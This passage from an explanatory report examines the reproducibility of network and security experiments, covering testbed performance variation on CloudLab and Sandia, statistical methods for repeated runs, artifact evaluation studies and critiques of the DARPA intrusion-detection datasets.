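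The evidence for the first half is narrower than the number of experiments suggests, because all of them used one simple exchange between a web client and a server, and neither program had to make many decisions. A difference in timing can also become a difference in behaviour when a program has a time limit. With the e1000 network driver, a small share of the Sandia runs stalled, typically for 13 seconds. The server behaved as if an acknowledgement from the client had never arrived, although the client had sent it. The stalls coincided with the driver locking up and resetting. A program that gave up after ten seconds would have reported an error or tried another server, changing its sequence of calls. TCP's behaviour also changed in the Purdue experiments, when overloaded Emulab routers forced the sender to stop and wait for its timers.

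The Sandia group could trace the stalls only because they had recorded what the kernel and the network were doing. Recording slowed the experiments, which ran 5 to 13 percent faster without it. On the physical testbed, the group captured packets on the machine running the test. On the virtual testbeds, they captured packets on the physical host, so those captures did not show any changes made by the virtual network card. When many containers ran at once, their tool for recording system calls dropped some calls, which corrupted the results.

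Running so many experiments also exposed faults that a few runs would not have revealed. The software sometimes failed to clean up after a run, and in one case it left a container's file system attached to the machine. Such leftovers can affect later runs, as they could in the Utah group's workbench. A rare bug in the packet recorder also crashed the whole system. People normally used these tools to build a network only a handful of times, so nobody had needed to fix either problem.

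Within a single configuration, most measurements barely varied, and for some the standard deviation was zero. Crussell and colleagues concluded that experiments of this kind may not need many repetitions. With so many runs, almost any difference between two platforms becomes statistically significant, so they recommend asking whether it is large enough to matter. Their example is a configuration that cuts delay by 0.1 percent, which could be a real improvement that nobody would notice. When researchers compare dozens of measurements at once, some will also differ by chance.

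A platform can vary little in one configuration and still be inaccurate, as the Italian Emulab results show. The variation may also grow when client-server pairs share machines. In the main experiments, each client and server had its own physical machine. By 2019 the group had begun running up to 80 pairs on shared machines, and in preliminary results performance fell sooner than they had expected. In some cases with two or four pairs, though, each pair ran faster than a single pair running alone.

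## Repeated measurement: how much identical machines differ

The operators of CloudLab, a testbed for cloud computing research, ran the same tests on hundreds of supposedly identical servers. Some results settled after about ten runs, while others needed hundreds (Maricq, Duplyakin and colleagues, *Taming Performance Variability*, 2018).

### Ten months on CloudLab

From 20 May 2017 to 1 April 2018, a script ran every six to eight hours at each of CloudLab's three sites, in Utah, Wisconsin and Clemson. Each time, it picked three to five idle servers, starting with any it had never tested. It measured how fast they copied data in memory, read and wrote their disks and, from about six months in, exchanged data with a fixed server at the same site. CloudLab gives each server to one user at a time, so nobody else's programs could slow a test down. Across six server models, the script tested 835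 of 1,018 servers in 10,400 runs, which produced 892,964 measurements.

Maricq and colleagues held the software constant to measure differences in hardware. Every run used the same operating system release and kernel. They excluded the fewer than 1 percent of runs that had slightly older versions of the compiler and the disk-testing program. They ended the data set on 1 April 2018 because CloudLab released disk images the next day with patches for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws whose fixes affect speed.

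The script could test only idle servers, so the data contain fewer measurements of popular server models and fewer from the busy weeks before conference deadlines. Half the servers had eight runs or fewer.

### How far the results spread

The study had 713 configurations, each defined as one server model running one test with one group of settings. For an overview, Maricq and colleagues chose 70 and calculated the coefficient of variation for each, after removing the few servers that behaved unlike the rest.

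| Test | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|
| Network bandwidth | below 0.1% |
| Most memory and disk tests | 0.3–9.0% |
| Memory tests on one Clemson model, the c6320 | 14.5–16.0% |
| Network latency | 16.9–29.2% |

Bandwidth was steady because nearly every run reached the link's fixed capacity. The typical result was 9.4 gigabits per second, with a standard deviation of only about 330 kilobits per second. Latency has no such limit. In the least steady configuration, it averaged 26.3 microseconds with a standard deviation of 7.7, so small delays inside the operating system made a large relative difference. That variation would hardly matter in an experiment with a 20-millisecond link, but it might in one that counts exchanges between neighbouring servers.

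The same device could also vary much more in one test than in another. Solid-state drives varied by 1 percent or less when thousands of requests were waiting, but by 9.86 percent when they handled one random read at a time, because those results fell into two clusters. Maricq and colleagues found no general pattern by server model or type of test. They suggest that experimenters expect coefficients of variation of up to about 10 percent from the hardware, and treat anything higher as a sign that they might improve the measurement.

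Processors don't fit that rule. For a follow-up study that began in August 2018, *On Studying CPU Performance of CloudLab Hardware*, Duplyakin, Uta and colleagues analysed over 1.3 million measurements from nearly 1,800 servers of 12 models. The c6320, the model with the unsteady memory tests, had coefficients of variation of up to 150 percent, and the next two most variable models reached nearly 60 and 30 percent. On the c6320, programs with 28 threads varied much more than programs with one, but two other models did not show this pattern.

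Many servers hold two processor chips of the same model, and Duplyakin and colleagues compared them. The two chips performed alike in most of 270 configurations. In one exception, the first chip produced a group of fast results that the second never matched, and the gap reached 15 percent. In another, the slowest results on one chip took almost five times as long as the fast ones. These slow results came from many different servers, so withdrawing one bad machine would not have fixed the problem. Duplyakin and colleagues did not try to find the causes. A researcher who rebuilds a network from a topology file would not normally know which chip her program ran on, or that the chip could affect her results.

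### A confidence interval for skewed results

Researchers often summarise repeated measurements with a mean and a standard deviation, then calculate a confidence interval from a formula that assumes a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. Maricq and colleagues tested this assumption and rejected it for 710 of their 713 configurations. The departures were also easy to see in the data. A disk or link can't exceed its top speed, so most measurements cluster just below it and the rest trail off towards slower values. Latency measurements cluster near a minimum and trail off towards higher values.

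Measurements from a single server looked closer to a normal distribution. For servers with at least 20 memory measurements, 26,695 of 42,680 data points passed the test. These samples were smaller, though, and small samples pass more easily.

Maricq and colleagues therefore recommend the median, the middle value when the measurements are in order, along with an interval that assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. The idea behind it is simple. Each measurement has an even chance of falling below the true median, so the number that do so behaves like the number of heads in *n* coin tosses. On average it is *n*/2, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. To get the interval, the researcher sorts her *n* measurements and takes the values at these two positions:

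lower position = (*n* − *z*√*n*) / 2, rounded down

upper position = 1 + (*n* + *z*√*n*) / 2, rounded up

Suppose she has timed 30 downloads. For 95 percent confidence, *z* is 1.96, and 1.96 times the square root of 30 is about 10.74. The lower position is (30 − 10.74)/2 = 9.63, which rounds down to 9. The upper position is 1 + (30 + 10.74)/2 = 21.37, which rounds up to 22. Her interval runs from the 9th fastest download to the 22nd. The rounding makes it slightly wider than necessary, and the exact coin-toss calculation gives 98.4 percent confidence.

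The two values need not be equally far from the median. If the 9th download took 19.9 seconds, the median was 20.1 and the 22nd took 23.5, her reader can see from the lopsided interval that slow downloads were common. But extreme values don't affect the interval, which would be the same whether the slowest download took 30 seconds or 300.

With ten measurements, the positions are 1 and 10, so the interval is the whole range of the results. With fewer than eight, the lower position is zero or less and the formula gives no interval. The formula applies to quantities such as times and speeds, while pass/fail results need an interval for a proportion. It also assumes that the runs are independent and conditions stay the same throughout.

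### How many runs are enough

By a textbook formula for normally distributed data, a researcher needs about (1.96*c*/*r*)² runs to estimate the mean to within *r* percent with 95 percent confidence, where *c* is the coefficient of variation in percent. If the variation doubles, she needs four times as many runs.

No such equation exists for a median when the distribution is unknown, so Maricq and colleagues estimate the number of runs needed from past measurements. Their program draws ten of a configuration's existing measurements at random and calculates the interval. It does this 200 times and averages the lower and upper bounds. If the average interval lies within 1 percent of the median, ten runs are enough. If not, the program repeats the process with larger samples until the interval is narrow enough or the data run out. The group put the tool online as CONFIRM so that CloudLab users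 could look up an estimate before starting.

A configuration with a coefficient of variation of 0.3 percent needed about 10 runs, and one with 9.0 percent needed up to 240. The program doesn't test numbers below 10, so the first configuration might need fewer.

The coefficient of variation is a poor guide to how many runs a particular test needs. Random reads needed 12 runs on Wisconsin's hard disks (1.0 percent) and 121 on Clemson's (5.0 percent). When the Clemson disks handled one request at a time, the coefficient was 8.1 percent and the estimate rose to 670 runs, almost all the data the group had. The textbook formula would have given about 250, because it uses only the standard deviation, while the confidence interval for a median depends on how the measurements are spread around the middle. If they fall into two clusters with a gap between them, the median can jump from one cluster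 to the other as new results come in.

Maricq and colleagues present these numbers as a starting point. The program averages over many random samples, so a researcher who stops at the recommended number still has to check her own interval, which may be too wide. The estimates also come from simple tests of single components, and a complete system may vary more or less than its disks.

### Finding the servers that don't match

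A testbed that treats servers of one model as interchangeable depends on those servers behaving alike. To find servers that didn't, Maricq and colleagues compared each server's results on several tests with the results of all the others of its model. They used maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that measures how far apart two groups of measurements are as whole distributions. It can detect a server that is consistently a little slow, or one whose average is normal but whose results are scattered, and a single extreme reading barely affects it.

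They ranked the servers, removed the least typical one, recalculated and repeated. The first two to seven removals for each model, about 2 percent of all servers, accounted for most of the improvement. Rankings based on random and on sequential disk access identified the same two servers, which suggests that the method was finding real faults.

The group estimated that four memory tests on nine normal Wisconsin servers would need between 10 and 33 runs. Adding a single bad server raised the estimates to between 54 and 68. If a researcher using all ten servers had stopped after ten runs, her medians would have fallen outside the intervals she would have got from the full number of runs.

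The ranges in the table above exclude these servers, so a user who got one would have seen more variation than the table shows. If she had kept the same bad server for the whole study, she might have seen less variation and reported a steady result that nobody could match on another machine.

### When one run changes the next

The newer of the Wisconsin site's two generations of server should have matched the older in the memory tests, but reached only about 12 gigabytes per second against 36. After a long search, the group traced this to an uneven arrangement of memory modules. They also found that running one particular test first made later memory tests on the same server up to three times faster until the server was rebooted. They would have missed this if they had always run the tests in the same order.

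Earlier tests affected solid-state drives for even longer. One drive's write speed rose and fell in a regular cycle over several months, although the script instructed the drive to discard its old data before every test. The drive seems to have postponed part of this work, and since few other people used it, each run began roughly where the last had stopped. Reloading a disk image would not have helped, because that replaces the files but not the drive's internal records. In both cases the runs were not independent, so the confidence intervals are not meaningful. Maricq and colleagues advise randomising the order of experiments and comparing the results in their original order with a shuffled copy.

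### Commercial clouds

Researchers who cannot get testbed machines often rent virtual machines from a commercial cloud, where they share hardware with other customers. Uta, Custura and colleagues (2020), in *Is Big Data Performance Reproducible in Modern Cloud Networks?*, examined 44 papers that reported cloud experiments at four leading conferences between 2008 and 2018. Over 60 percent left out basic details, such as the number of repetitions or whether a figure was a mean or a median. Of those that specified their experiments properly, 76 percent used no more than 15 repetitions, and most used 3, 5 or 10.

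Uta and colleagues tested what so few runs can miss by imitating the bandwidth of eight real clouds on a private cluster and running a data-analysis program 50 times under each. The median of three runs fell outside the 50-run confidence interval for six of the eight clouds, and the median of ten runs did so for three. But even with well-behaved data, a three-run median would miss a 50-run interval more than half the time, because the interval is much narrower than the spread of three-run medians. The count shows that three runs are imprecise, but not how far off their medians were.

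Their measurements on real clouds are more worrying. On Google's cloud and a Dutch research cloud, the variation looked like random noise, and a researcher could get an interval within 1 percent of the median with 70 or more runs. But on Amazon's cloud, a typical virtual machine sent data at 10 gigabits per second for about ten minutes, then slowed to about 1 and needed several minutes of rest to recover fully. Uta and colleagues concluded that Amazon gives each machine an allowance of fast traffic that heavy use drains faster than it refills.

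A network-heavy test run repeatedly on one of these machines will be fast at first and slow later. Uta and colleagues imitated this on their own machines by giving later runs smaller network budgets. For one database query, the confidence interval widened as they added runs, when it should have narrowed. By the time the budget had run out, 80 percent of the queries had medians that were off by more than 10 percent. The group chose how fast the budget shrank, so the 80 percent figure applies to that schedule and not to cloud experiments in general.

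They advise starting each experiment on fresh virtual machines, or leaving the old ones idle between runs. They recommend publishing a few simple network measurements with the results and repeating them before any new experiment. In August 2019, after months of steady behaviour, some of their new Amazon machines had half the usual bandwidth. A researcher without earlier measurements could easily have blamed her own software.

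### Two identical systems, 38 percent apart

Most cloud experiments compare two systems, and changing conditions can make one look better than the other. In *Conducting Repeatable Experiments in Highly Variable Cloud Computing Environments*, Abedi and Brecht tested the usual ways of comparing systems on month-long records from Amazon's cloud, which another group had collected in 2010 by running the same benchmarks every hour. They labelled some of the measurements A and others B. Both sets came from the same program on the same kind of machine, so any reported difference between them had to be false.

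Researchers commonly run all their trials of A and then all their trials of B. Abedi and Brecht treated 20 consecutive measurements of the same system as A and the next 20 as B, calculated a 95 percent confidence interval for each mean, and counted the two as different if the intervals did not overlap. In 12 of the 14 records, between 4 and 15 percent of comparisons showed a difference, while under steady conditions less than 1 percent should. In the worst case, the system appeared 37.8 percent faster in one set of trials than in the other.

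That figure is the largest error in any of the records, so it shouldn't be taken as typical. The trials were also an hour apart, so conditions had 20 hours to change during each block. With one-minute trials, there would be less drift within a block, but the whole block for A might fall in a slow period and the block for B in a fast one. The confidence interval would not show this, because it reflects only the variation within each block.

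Abedi and Brecht's remedy is to mix the trials. In the simplest version, the researcher alternates A, B, A, B, so that both systems run under similar conditions. This removed the false differences from two of the records but not from a third, in which odd-numbered trials were slower than even-numbered ones for much of an 80-hour stretch, approximately. Whatever was slowing the cloud down recurred in step with the trials, so it always affected the same system. The final version, randomised multiple interleaved trials, avoids this by running every system once per round, in a new random order each round. This produced no false differences in any of the three records.

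A method that never reported a difference would also pass this test, and Abedi and Brecht did not check how well theirs detects real ones. They acknowledge that it may miss small differences when conditions vary a lot. Mixing the trials makes both intervals wider because each system runs in both good and bad periods. A researcher can recover some precision by calculating the difference between A and B within each round, when they ran under similar conditions.

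Randomising the order also does not remove the effects of one run on the next. If A sends far more data than B on an Amazon machine, A will run down the traffic budget and B will often start with what is left. B then looks slower than it is, even when the order is random. The researcher has to reset the machines as well.

### Why Sandia saw so little variation

Sandia's tests with a web client and server seem to contradict much of this, because most measurements barely changed from run to run. *Virtually the Same* (Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues, 2019) reports how many pages per second the client received, with 95 percent confidence intervals from ten runs of each configuration. Multiplying the half-width of each interval by √10/1.96 gives the standard deviation, and dividing that by the mean gives a coefficient of variation to compare with CloudLab's. The two virtual columns in the table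 differ in the network driver. The e1000 driver imitates a real network card, while virtio was designed to make virtual machines faster.

| Link speed and page size | Physical machines | Virtual, virtio | Virtual, e1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps, 500 bytes | 0.8% | 1.7% | 18% |
| 1 Gbps, 1 MB | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 1 Gbps, 16 MB | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 10 Gbps, 500 bytes | 1.2% | 1.7% | 21% |
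| 10 Gbps, 1 MB | 0.6% | 9.8% | 23% |
| 10 Gbps, 16 MB | 1.0% | 10% | 12% |

The results with almost no variation come from large pages on the slower link. The client received about 112 one-megabyte pages per second, close to the most a gigabit link can carry. CloudLab's bandwidth tests also filled their links and varied just as little. Where the link was not the limit, Sandia's virtual machines varied at least as much as CloudLab's disks and memory. When results vary by 10 percent, it takes nearly 400 runs to get the mean to within 1 percent, according to the textbook formula.

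Many of Sandia's other measurements were counts that the software largely determines, such as the bytes sent for each page. But some counts varied. With virtio, a 16-megabyte page took 1,087 packets on average, with a standard deviation of 706. Each run also lasted up to 90 seconds and could include 500,000 requests, so its average hid most of the variation between individual requests.

The choice of machines explains some of the remaining gap. For these figures, the Sandia group used one pair of identical servers for the physical tests and another for the virtual ones, so differences between servers could not appear within a column. CloudLab's figures combine hundreds of servers. In the Italian Emulab tests, rebuilding the network on any PCs of the same type roughly doubled the maximum variation. But Crussell and colleagues still found little variation in most measurements when Sandia's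 later experiments ran on up to 48 machines at once. Neither group separated variation within a server from variation between servers, so the data cannot show how much of the gap comes from the choice of machines.

The groups also wanted different levels of precision. Crussell and colleagues called two testbeds similar if their averages were within 10 percent, while Maricq and colleagues wanted to estimate a median to within 1 percent. By the textbook formula, a measurement that varies by 2 percent needs one run to meet the 10 percent standard and about 16 to meet the 1 percent standard.

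Sandia's advice therefore seems sound for tests that fill a link or count fixed steps on machines that nobody else is using, when only large differences matter. Even then, repeating the runs can help catch rare faults, such as Sandia's driver stalls. If a fault like that appears in one run in 50, a researcher who does ten runs will miss it about four times out of five.

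## Re-runs and audits: what happened when others checked published experiments

The CloudLab and Sandia groups repeated their own tests on machines they knew, and could investigate odd results. Someone checking another group's work has the paper, sometimes the code, and perhaps an author willing to answer email. Stanford University students have tried to check networking papers this way, and other researchers have tried it with far more security papers.

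### A networking course built on other people's results

Starting in 2012, students in Stanford's graduate networking course worked in pairs for three weeks to reproduce a published result. *Learning Networking by Reproducing Research Results* (Yan and McKeown, 2017) reports that 200 students attempted results from 40 papers in the first five years. By 2020, more than 500 students had attempted results from more than 50 papers, according to the abstract of Yan's talk at the 3rd International Workshop on Practical Reproducible Evaluation of Systems (P-RECS 2020).

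Each pair of students chose a figure or table that mattered to the paper's argument, and the teaching staff helped them contact the authors. Most pairs rebuilt the experiment in an emulator such as Mininet on a rented Amazon server. They published their code, data and a snapshot of the server, and another pair then had to install and run everything. In ACM's terms, the second pair's run was reproduction, while the original rebuild was often closer to replication because many students wrote their own software and changed the platform.

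Yan and McKeown counted a project as successful if the students recreated the experiment, got results with a similar shape and could justify any differences. A "large majority" succeeded. The standard was loose because the projects were for teaching, and the article is an editorial that was not peer-reviewed. The students also knew what answer to expect. One pair found that settings from the original simulation did not work in their emulation, and adjusted them until they got the published result. This is a normal way to debug a system, but it makes it hard for a check to contradict the original paper.

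Most of the failures came from students taking on too much. Some chose an emulator that couldn't do what the experiment needed, and one pair ran out of time looking for a program to solve the equations in a video-streaming paper. Other failures had more to do with the original work. One group tested a 1993 claim that RED, a scheme in which routers start dropping packets before their queues are full, gives much higher throughput than ordinary queues when the queues are short. In most of the students' tests, the two performed equally well. The likeliest explanation is that TCP had changed since 1993, so the original result may have been correct for the version used then.

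Another group of students compared Hedera, a system that moves large transfers onto less busy paths in a data centre, with ECMP, a standard method that spreads transfers over the available paths without considering how busy each one is. Hedera performed as published, both on physical equipment and in Mininet, but ECMP did significantly better on the students' hardware than the paper had reported. When the students turned on spanning tree, a protocol that disables redundant links to stop packets from circulating in loops, they got the paper's poor ECMP results. A data centre would not normally run ECMP this way, since spanning tree removes the extra paths that ECMP needs. If the original authors had left it on, their paper overstated Hedera's advantage. The students asked them, but the testbed had been dismantled years earlier and they could not check.

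### What an artifact badge certifies

Conferences have set up their own checks, called artifact evaluation, in which volunteers examine the code and data behind accepted papers and award badges. Software engineers piloted it in 2011. Two security conferences, ACM WiSec and ACSAC, adopted it in 2017, and USENIX Security, one of the field's four leading conferences, followed in 2020. *Enabling Reproducibility through the SPHERE Research Infrastructure* (Mirkovic, Kocoloski and Balenson, 2024) reports that the SPHERE team has assisted the evaluation committee at CoNEXT, a networking conference.

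The "Artifacts Available" badge means that the public can obtain the materials. According to secartifacts, a website for security conferences' artifact evaluations, "Artifacts Functional" means that the committee found the materials documented and complete, and that the software runs. "Results Reproduced" means that the committee obtained the paper's main results with the authors' materials.

An artifact can be functional without having produced the numbers in the paper. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) gives the example of an author who submits working code but publishes figures from a different, more favourable run. At most conferences, artifact evaluation is also optional and takes place after acceptance, so a failure does not stop publication.

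Reviewers also have to use their own judgement. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026) criticises the badge rules for describing what each badge represents but not how to verify it. If a paper reports 90 megabits per second and a reviewer measures 85, she has to decide whether the claim still holds. The work is also slow. Each reviewer typically handles one to three artifacts, and the systems conference EuroSys needed 98 committee members in 2025.

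In 2022, authors submitted 114 artifacts to USENIX Security. The committee found 107 available and 98 functional, and reproduced the results of 65. The other 49 did not necessarily fail, since their authors may not have asked the committee to reproduce the results.

Later checks have mostly supported the badges. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, followed the supplied instructions for 19 of the 2022 artifacts and agreed with the committee on 15. Most disagreements came from missing packages or from data available to the committee but not to the public. In *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (2025), Olszewski, Lu and colleagues examined 22 artifacts from WiSec and ACSAC with the Results Reproduced badge. About two-thirds ran, some after small edits. They also found an artifact with all three badges whose public files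 produced only supplementary figures.

How a committee reviews artifacts seems to affect whether they run. At WiSec, authors submitted a virtual machine, and the committee tried it and reported back. At ACSAC, authors and reviewers exchanged corrections for a month. Artifacts that went through ACSAC's process were more likely to run than those that did not (95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 54 percentage points). For WiSec the interval was −18 to 27, so the data show no clear effect. But authors choose whether to submit, and those with working code are probably more willing, so the difference at ACSAC may partly reflect who submitted.

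### How much released work runs

Most published work never goes through a committee. In a 2023 study, Olszewski and colleagues collected 744 papers that used machine learning from the four leading security conferences from 2013 to 2022. They found code for 298. They spent up to an hour getting each artifact to work, and let programs that had to train a model run for up to ten hours. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5 percent of the published figure.

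The researchers could not get 56 percent of the artifacts to run. Another 18 percent ran but lacked a setting, a file or usable output, and 4 percent gave different results. Fifty-nine artifacts reproduced their paper's results, which is 20 percent of the artifacts and about 8 percent of all 744 papers.

The 2025 study covered every paper from four applied security conferences between 2013 and 2023. Only 78 of the 2,009 papers, or 3.9 percent, had an artifact that ran and was designed to reproduce the paper's findings. Many of the other artifacts were tools without scripts for the experiments. From 2013 to 2023, the share of papers with artifacts rose from 3.3 to 50.2 percent, and the share with artifacts that ran rose from 0.8 to 21.0 percent. Newer code has had less time to break, which may explain some of the improvement.

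The newest figures come from *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, 2026), which describes Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson's attempt to use 97 artifacts that had already earned one of their conference's highest badges. About 12 percent had disappeared or lacked essential parts, which left 85. Of these, 23 needed hardware or software that the researchers did not assume a typical user would have. They got 43 of the remaining 62 running within an hour, and 23 of those took less than ten minutes of active work. According to the abstract of the study, *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, the sample came from a recent year and from 2020, so some of the artifacts were several years old.

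In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) audited a newer field, the use of language models to help confirm software vulnerabilities. He found 104 papers from 2023 to 2026, 59 of which had artifacts he could access. Of the 18 he sampled, 10 completed the steps their authors described.

| Study | Papers | Artifacts found | Artifacts that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olszewski and colleagues, 2023 | 744 | 298 (40%) | 44% |
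| Olszewski and colleagues, 2025 | 2,009 | 579 (29%) | 35% |
| Ballon, badged artifacts only | 97 | 85 complete | 43 of 97 (44%) |
| Chen | 104 | 59 (57%) | 10 of 18 sampled (56%) |

The figures in the last column are not directly comparable. Chen's sample is small, and the 2025 figure counts artifacts as not running if they needed equipment the researchers lacked. An hour is also a short time to get a complicated system working. The group at Calvin College needed months to get its copy of Emulab working properly, and with an author's help, someone could probably get many of the failed artifacts running. The studies measured how easily a stranger can use published work, and the original results may have been right even when the code no longer runs.

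### The DARPA intrusion-detection evaluations

A successful re-run shows little if the experiment was unrealistic. The best-known case in network security involves a set of recordings that anyone could replay exactly.

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory evaluated intrusion detection systems, which monitor networks or computers for signs of attack and raise an alarm. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had funded both the systems and the evaluation. Recording a real network would have raised privacy problems, so the laboratory built an emulated one and generated both the ordinary traffic and the attacks. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes background traffic similar to that of a government site with hundreds of users on thousands of hosts. The recordings covered three weeks for training the detectors and two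 for testing them, and included more than 200 instances of 58 types of attack. Eight sites took part, and the evaluators reported low false alarm rates, fewer than ten a day.

McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, reviewed the published record of these evaluations, mainly the first, without running any experiments. His main complaint was that the laboratory had published too little for anyone to judge whether its traffic was realistic. The laboratory claimed that the traffic resembled samples taken over several months at Air Force bases, but gave neither the statistics behind the claim nor the test of similarity, except for the text of email messages, where the frequencies of words and word pairs matched.

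McHugh stressed the ordinary traffic because false alarms depend mostly on it. A detector that raises an alarm at every malformed packet will look excellent on a network where harmless programs never send one. On a real network, where they often do, the same detector might overwhelm its operator with false alarms.

He also questioned how the laboratory scored the detectors. Each detector's developers ran it themselves and adapted the data to suit it. Some detectors examined only certain protocols or attacks, so they had fewer chances to raise a false alarm, but the laboratory published false alarms per day without noting this. It presented its results as curves showing how many attacks a detector caught as its operator allowed more false alarms. McHugh thought this favoured detectors that developers could tune to a known mix of attacks and ordinary traffic, a mix that nobody knows in advance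 on a live network.

McHugh showed that the laboratory had not demonstrated its traffic was realistic, but the traffic could still have been realistic enough. Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan tested this in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data for Network Anomaly Detection* (2003) by comparing the 1999 recordings with traffic from a server at their university, the Florida Institute of Technology. They found that many features that varied widely in the real traffic took only a few values in the synthetic traffic.

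The clearest example is the "time to live", a number in every Internet packet that each router on the way reduces by one. Most ordinary packets in the Lincoln recordings arrived with values of 127 or 254, while values of 126 and 253 appeared only in attack traffic. Computers commonly start this number at 128 or 255, so the attack packets had probably crossed one more router than the others, a side effect of where the laboratory had placed the attacking machines.

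Mahoney and Chan studied anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. Such a detector could learn from the training weeks that 126 was unusual, then catch attacks by checking for that number alone. It would score well, and other laboratories would get the same score from the same recordings. On a real network, where packets arrive from many distances, this method would be useless.

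Mahoney and Chan mixed real traffic into the recordings so that the detectors could no longer rely on regularities in the synthetic traffic. The detectors then caught fewer attacks, but more of their alarms were related to the attack itself. Sometimes the researchers had to modify a detector or the real traffic to keep the detector from learning the two kinds of traffic separately. The real traffic came from a single university server, so results on the mixture still don't show how a detector would perform elsewhere.

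According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Intrusion Detection evaluation*, the laboratory's work produced the first standard collections of test data and the first formal, repeatable evaluations of intrusion detection systems. McHugh accepted much of this, calling the work the only large-scale attempt at an objective evaluation that he knew of, and the recordings the only substantial data for repeatable comparisons. Publishing the recordings also made criticism possible, since Mahoney and Chan needed the packets to find the telltale values.

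A test that makes all detectors look better than they are can still be useful for comparing them, as long as its errors affect them about equally. The Lincoln recordings don't meet this condition, because one detector may use the time-to-live values while another ignores them, and the first will then rank higher for no good reason. McHugh quotes Stephen Moshier, an early researcher on picking out words in recorded speech, who found that comparisons between techniques were generally invalid because a different test collection changed the outcome. The results became stable only when he used a much larger collection. The recordings are probably more useful for exposing weak detectors, since one that misses an attack in such tidy traffic is unlikely to find it on a busier network.

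### Why checks fail, and where a shared testbed would help

Missing settings are a common cause of failure. In the 2023 study, 267 of the 744 papers did not describe the settings of their machine-learning models, and another 165 described them only in part. In the Stanford course, the students had to invent the traffic for 14 of the 40 papers. A shared testbed automatically prevents some of these omissions, because a topology file must specify the links and machines to work, and a saved disk image includes configuration files that nobody thought to mention. But the testbed won't preserve the traffic unless the author also stores the traffic generator and its inputs.

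Software that has changed or disappeared was the most common problem in the 2023 study. Many artifacts didn't specify which versions of third-party packages they needed, and they no longer worked with the current ones. Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson found that three artifacts that had worked during their evaluation no longer did four months later. A disk image avoids this for as long as the testbed keeps it and has machines that can run it. In *Living Artifacts* (2026), Mirkovic and Balenson therefore argue that researchers should keep artifacts running on public infrastructure and let others update them. Both work on SPHERE, which could host such artifacts, so they have an interest in the proposal, but their measurements support it.

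Repairing the software environment may fix fewer studies than one would hope. When Chen repaired only the environment, the number of artifacts that completed their steps rose from 10 to 11 of 18. The other seven evidently had further problems. The sample is small and covers one specialised field, but the result is a reason to doubt that a perfect disk image would fix most failures.

Missing equipment can also prevent a re-run. In the 2025 study, 11 percent of artifacts needed equipment or a licence that the researchers did not have. In the 2023 study, one artifact lacked its data, and collecting more required a $1,000 oscilloscope. A shared testbed solves this problem for any equipment it owns, because other researchers can use the same machines as the author. For 2026, IEEE S&P, another leading security conference, required authors to test their code on public research infrastructure whenever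 possible, and reviewers evaluated more than half of the artifacts on SPHERE. Researchers lose this access when the facility closes, as happened with DETERLab and ExoGENI.

If the Hedera experiments had run on Emulab, the students could at least have rerun the ECMP test on similar machines, but they might still not have found the cause. Spanning tree is a setting on the switches, which on Emulab belong to the testbed, so the topology file would not record it. If the operators had changed the setting since, the rerun would have produced a different result without showing why.

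Undocumented steps are harder to prevent because the person who took them often doesn't remember them as steps. In the 2023 study, 13 percent of the artifacts had an instruction file containing only a title. One artifact had more than 70 files and no instructions, and its main program was commented out, so running it did nothing. Instructions help. In the 2025 study, nearly half of the artifacts with complete instructions ran, compared with 20 percent of those with an empty file. Recording tools like the Utah group's workbench could capture the steps people don't write down, if researchers use them from the start.

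A testbed also limits the damage from steps that a checker doesn't know about. One artifact in the 2025 study turned off a Linux security feature that makes memory addresses hard to guess, and never turned it back on. The instructions didn't mention this. The change could persist unnoticed on a researcher's own computer, but Emulab would erase it when reloading the disk.

Unrepresentative traffic is the failure a shared testbed does least to prevent. A testbed would have delivered the Lincoln traffic, flaws included, to every laboratory. The problem persisted after the 1990s. According to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 security papers from leading conferences between 2011 and 2021 and found that 90 percent had sampling bias, meaning that their data did not represent the situation they were meant to describe. Most also evaluated their systems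 only in the laboratory.

Re-running the same code also repeats its mistakes, as Olszewski and colleagues note in the 2023 study. To find a mistake, someone usually has to write a new version of the code, as the Stanford students did, or collect new data, as Mahoney and Chan did. In *SoK*, Olszewski, Tucker and colleagues make the same point about security research in general. They think reproduction has received attention but replication still lacks a precise definition.

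### The work that nobody checks

These success rates cover only work that somebody could check. In the 2023 study, 60 percent of the papers released no code, and nobody knows how many of their results would hold up. Of the papers that withheld their data, about 90 percent gave no reason. Sensitive data and trade secrets can be good reasons, but when a paper gives none, readers can't rule out carelessness or doubtful results.

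Authors who release their code probably take more care than those who don't, and those who apply for a badge probably take more care still. So the rates for released artifacts are most likely higher than they would be if everyone had to release their code. The Stanford figures have a similar bias, since students tended to pick papers whose experiments were easy to set up in an emulator.

Large network experiments are especially likely to go unchecked. Olszewski and colleagues chose machine-learning papers for the 2023 study partly because machine learning needs less specialised equipment than fields such as wireless networking. Only 20 percent of the artifacts from WiSec, a wireless security conference, ran in the 2025 study, compared with 40 percent of those from ACSAC. A reviewer repeating a 20-machine experiment also has to get the machines, and Emulab refused half of all requests of that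 size. Studies that depended on commercial routers or on the state of the live Internet are even harder to repeat.

Conferences are beginning to reduce this bias by making release compulsory. USENIX Security now requires all accepted papers to earn the Available badge by placing their materials in a permanent public archive. Authors who would previously have kept their code private will now release it, so the share of released artifacts that run may fall at first, even if the research is no worse.

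## Published tests of AI agents in emulated networks

Conferences decide which papers to accept, so they can require authors to release their code. But government institutes and AI companies announce many tests of AI agents only in blog posts and reports, and a reader who wants to repeat one may not be able to get the network or the exact model.

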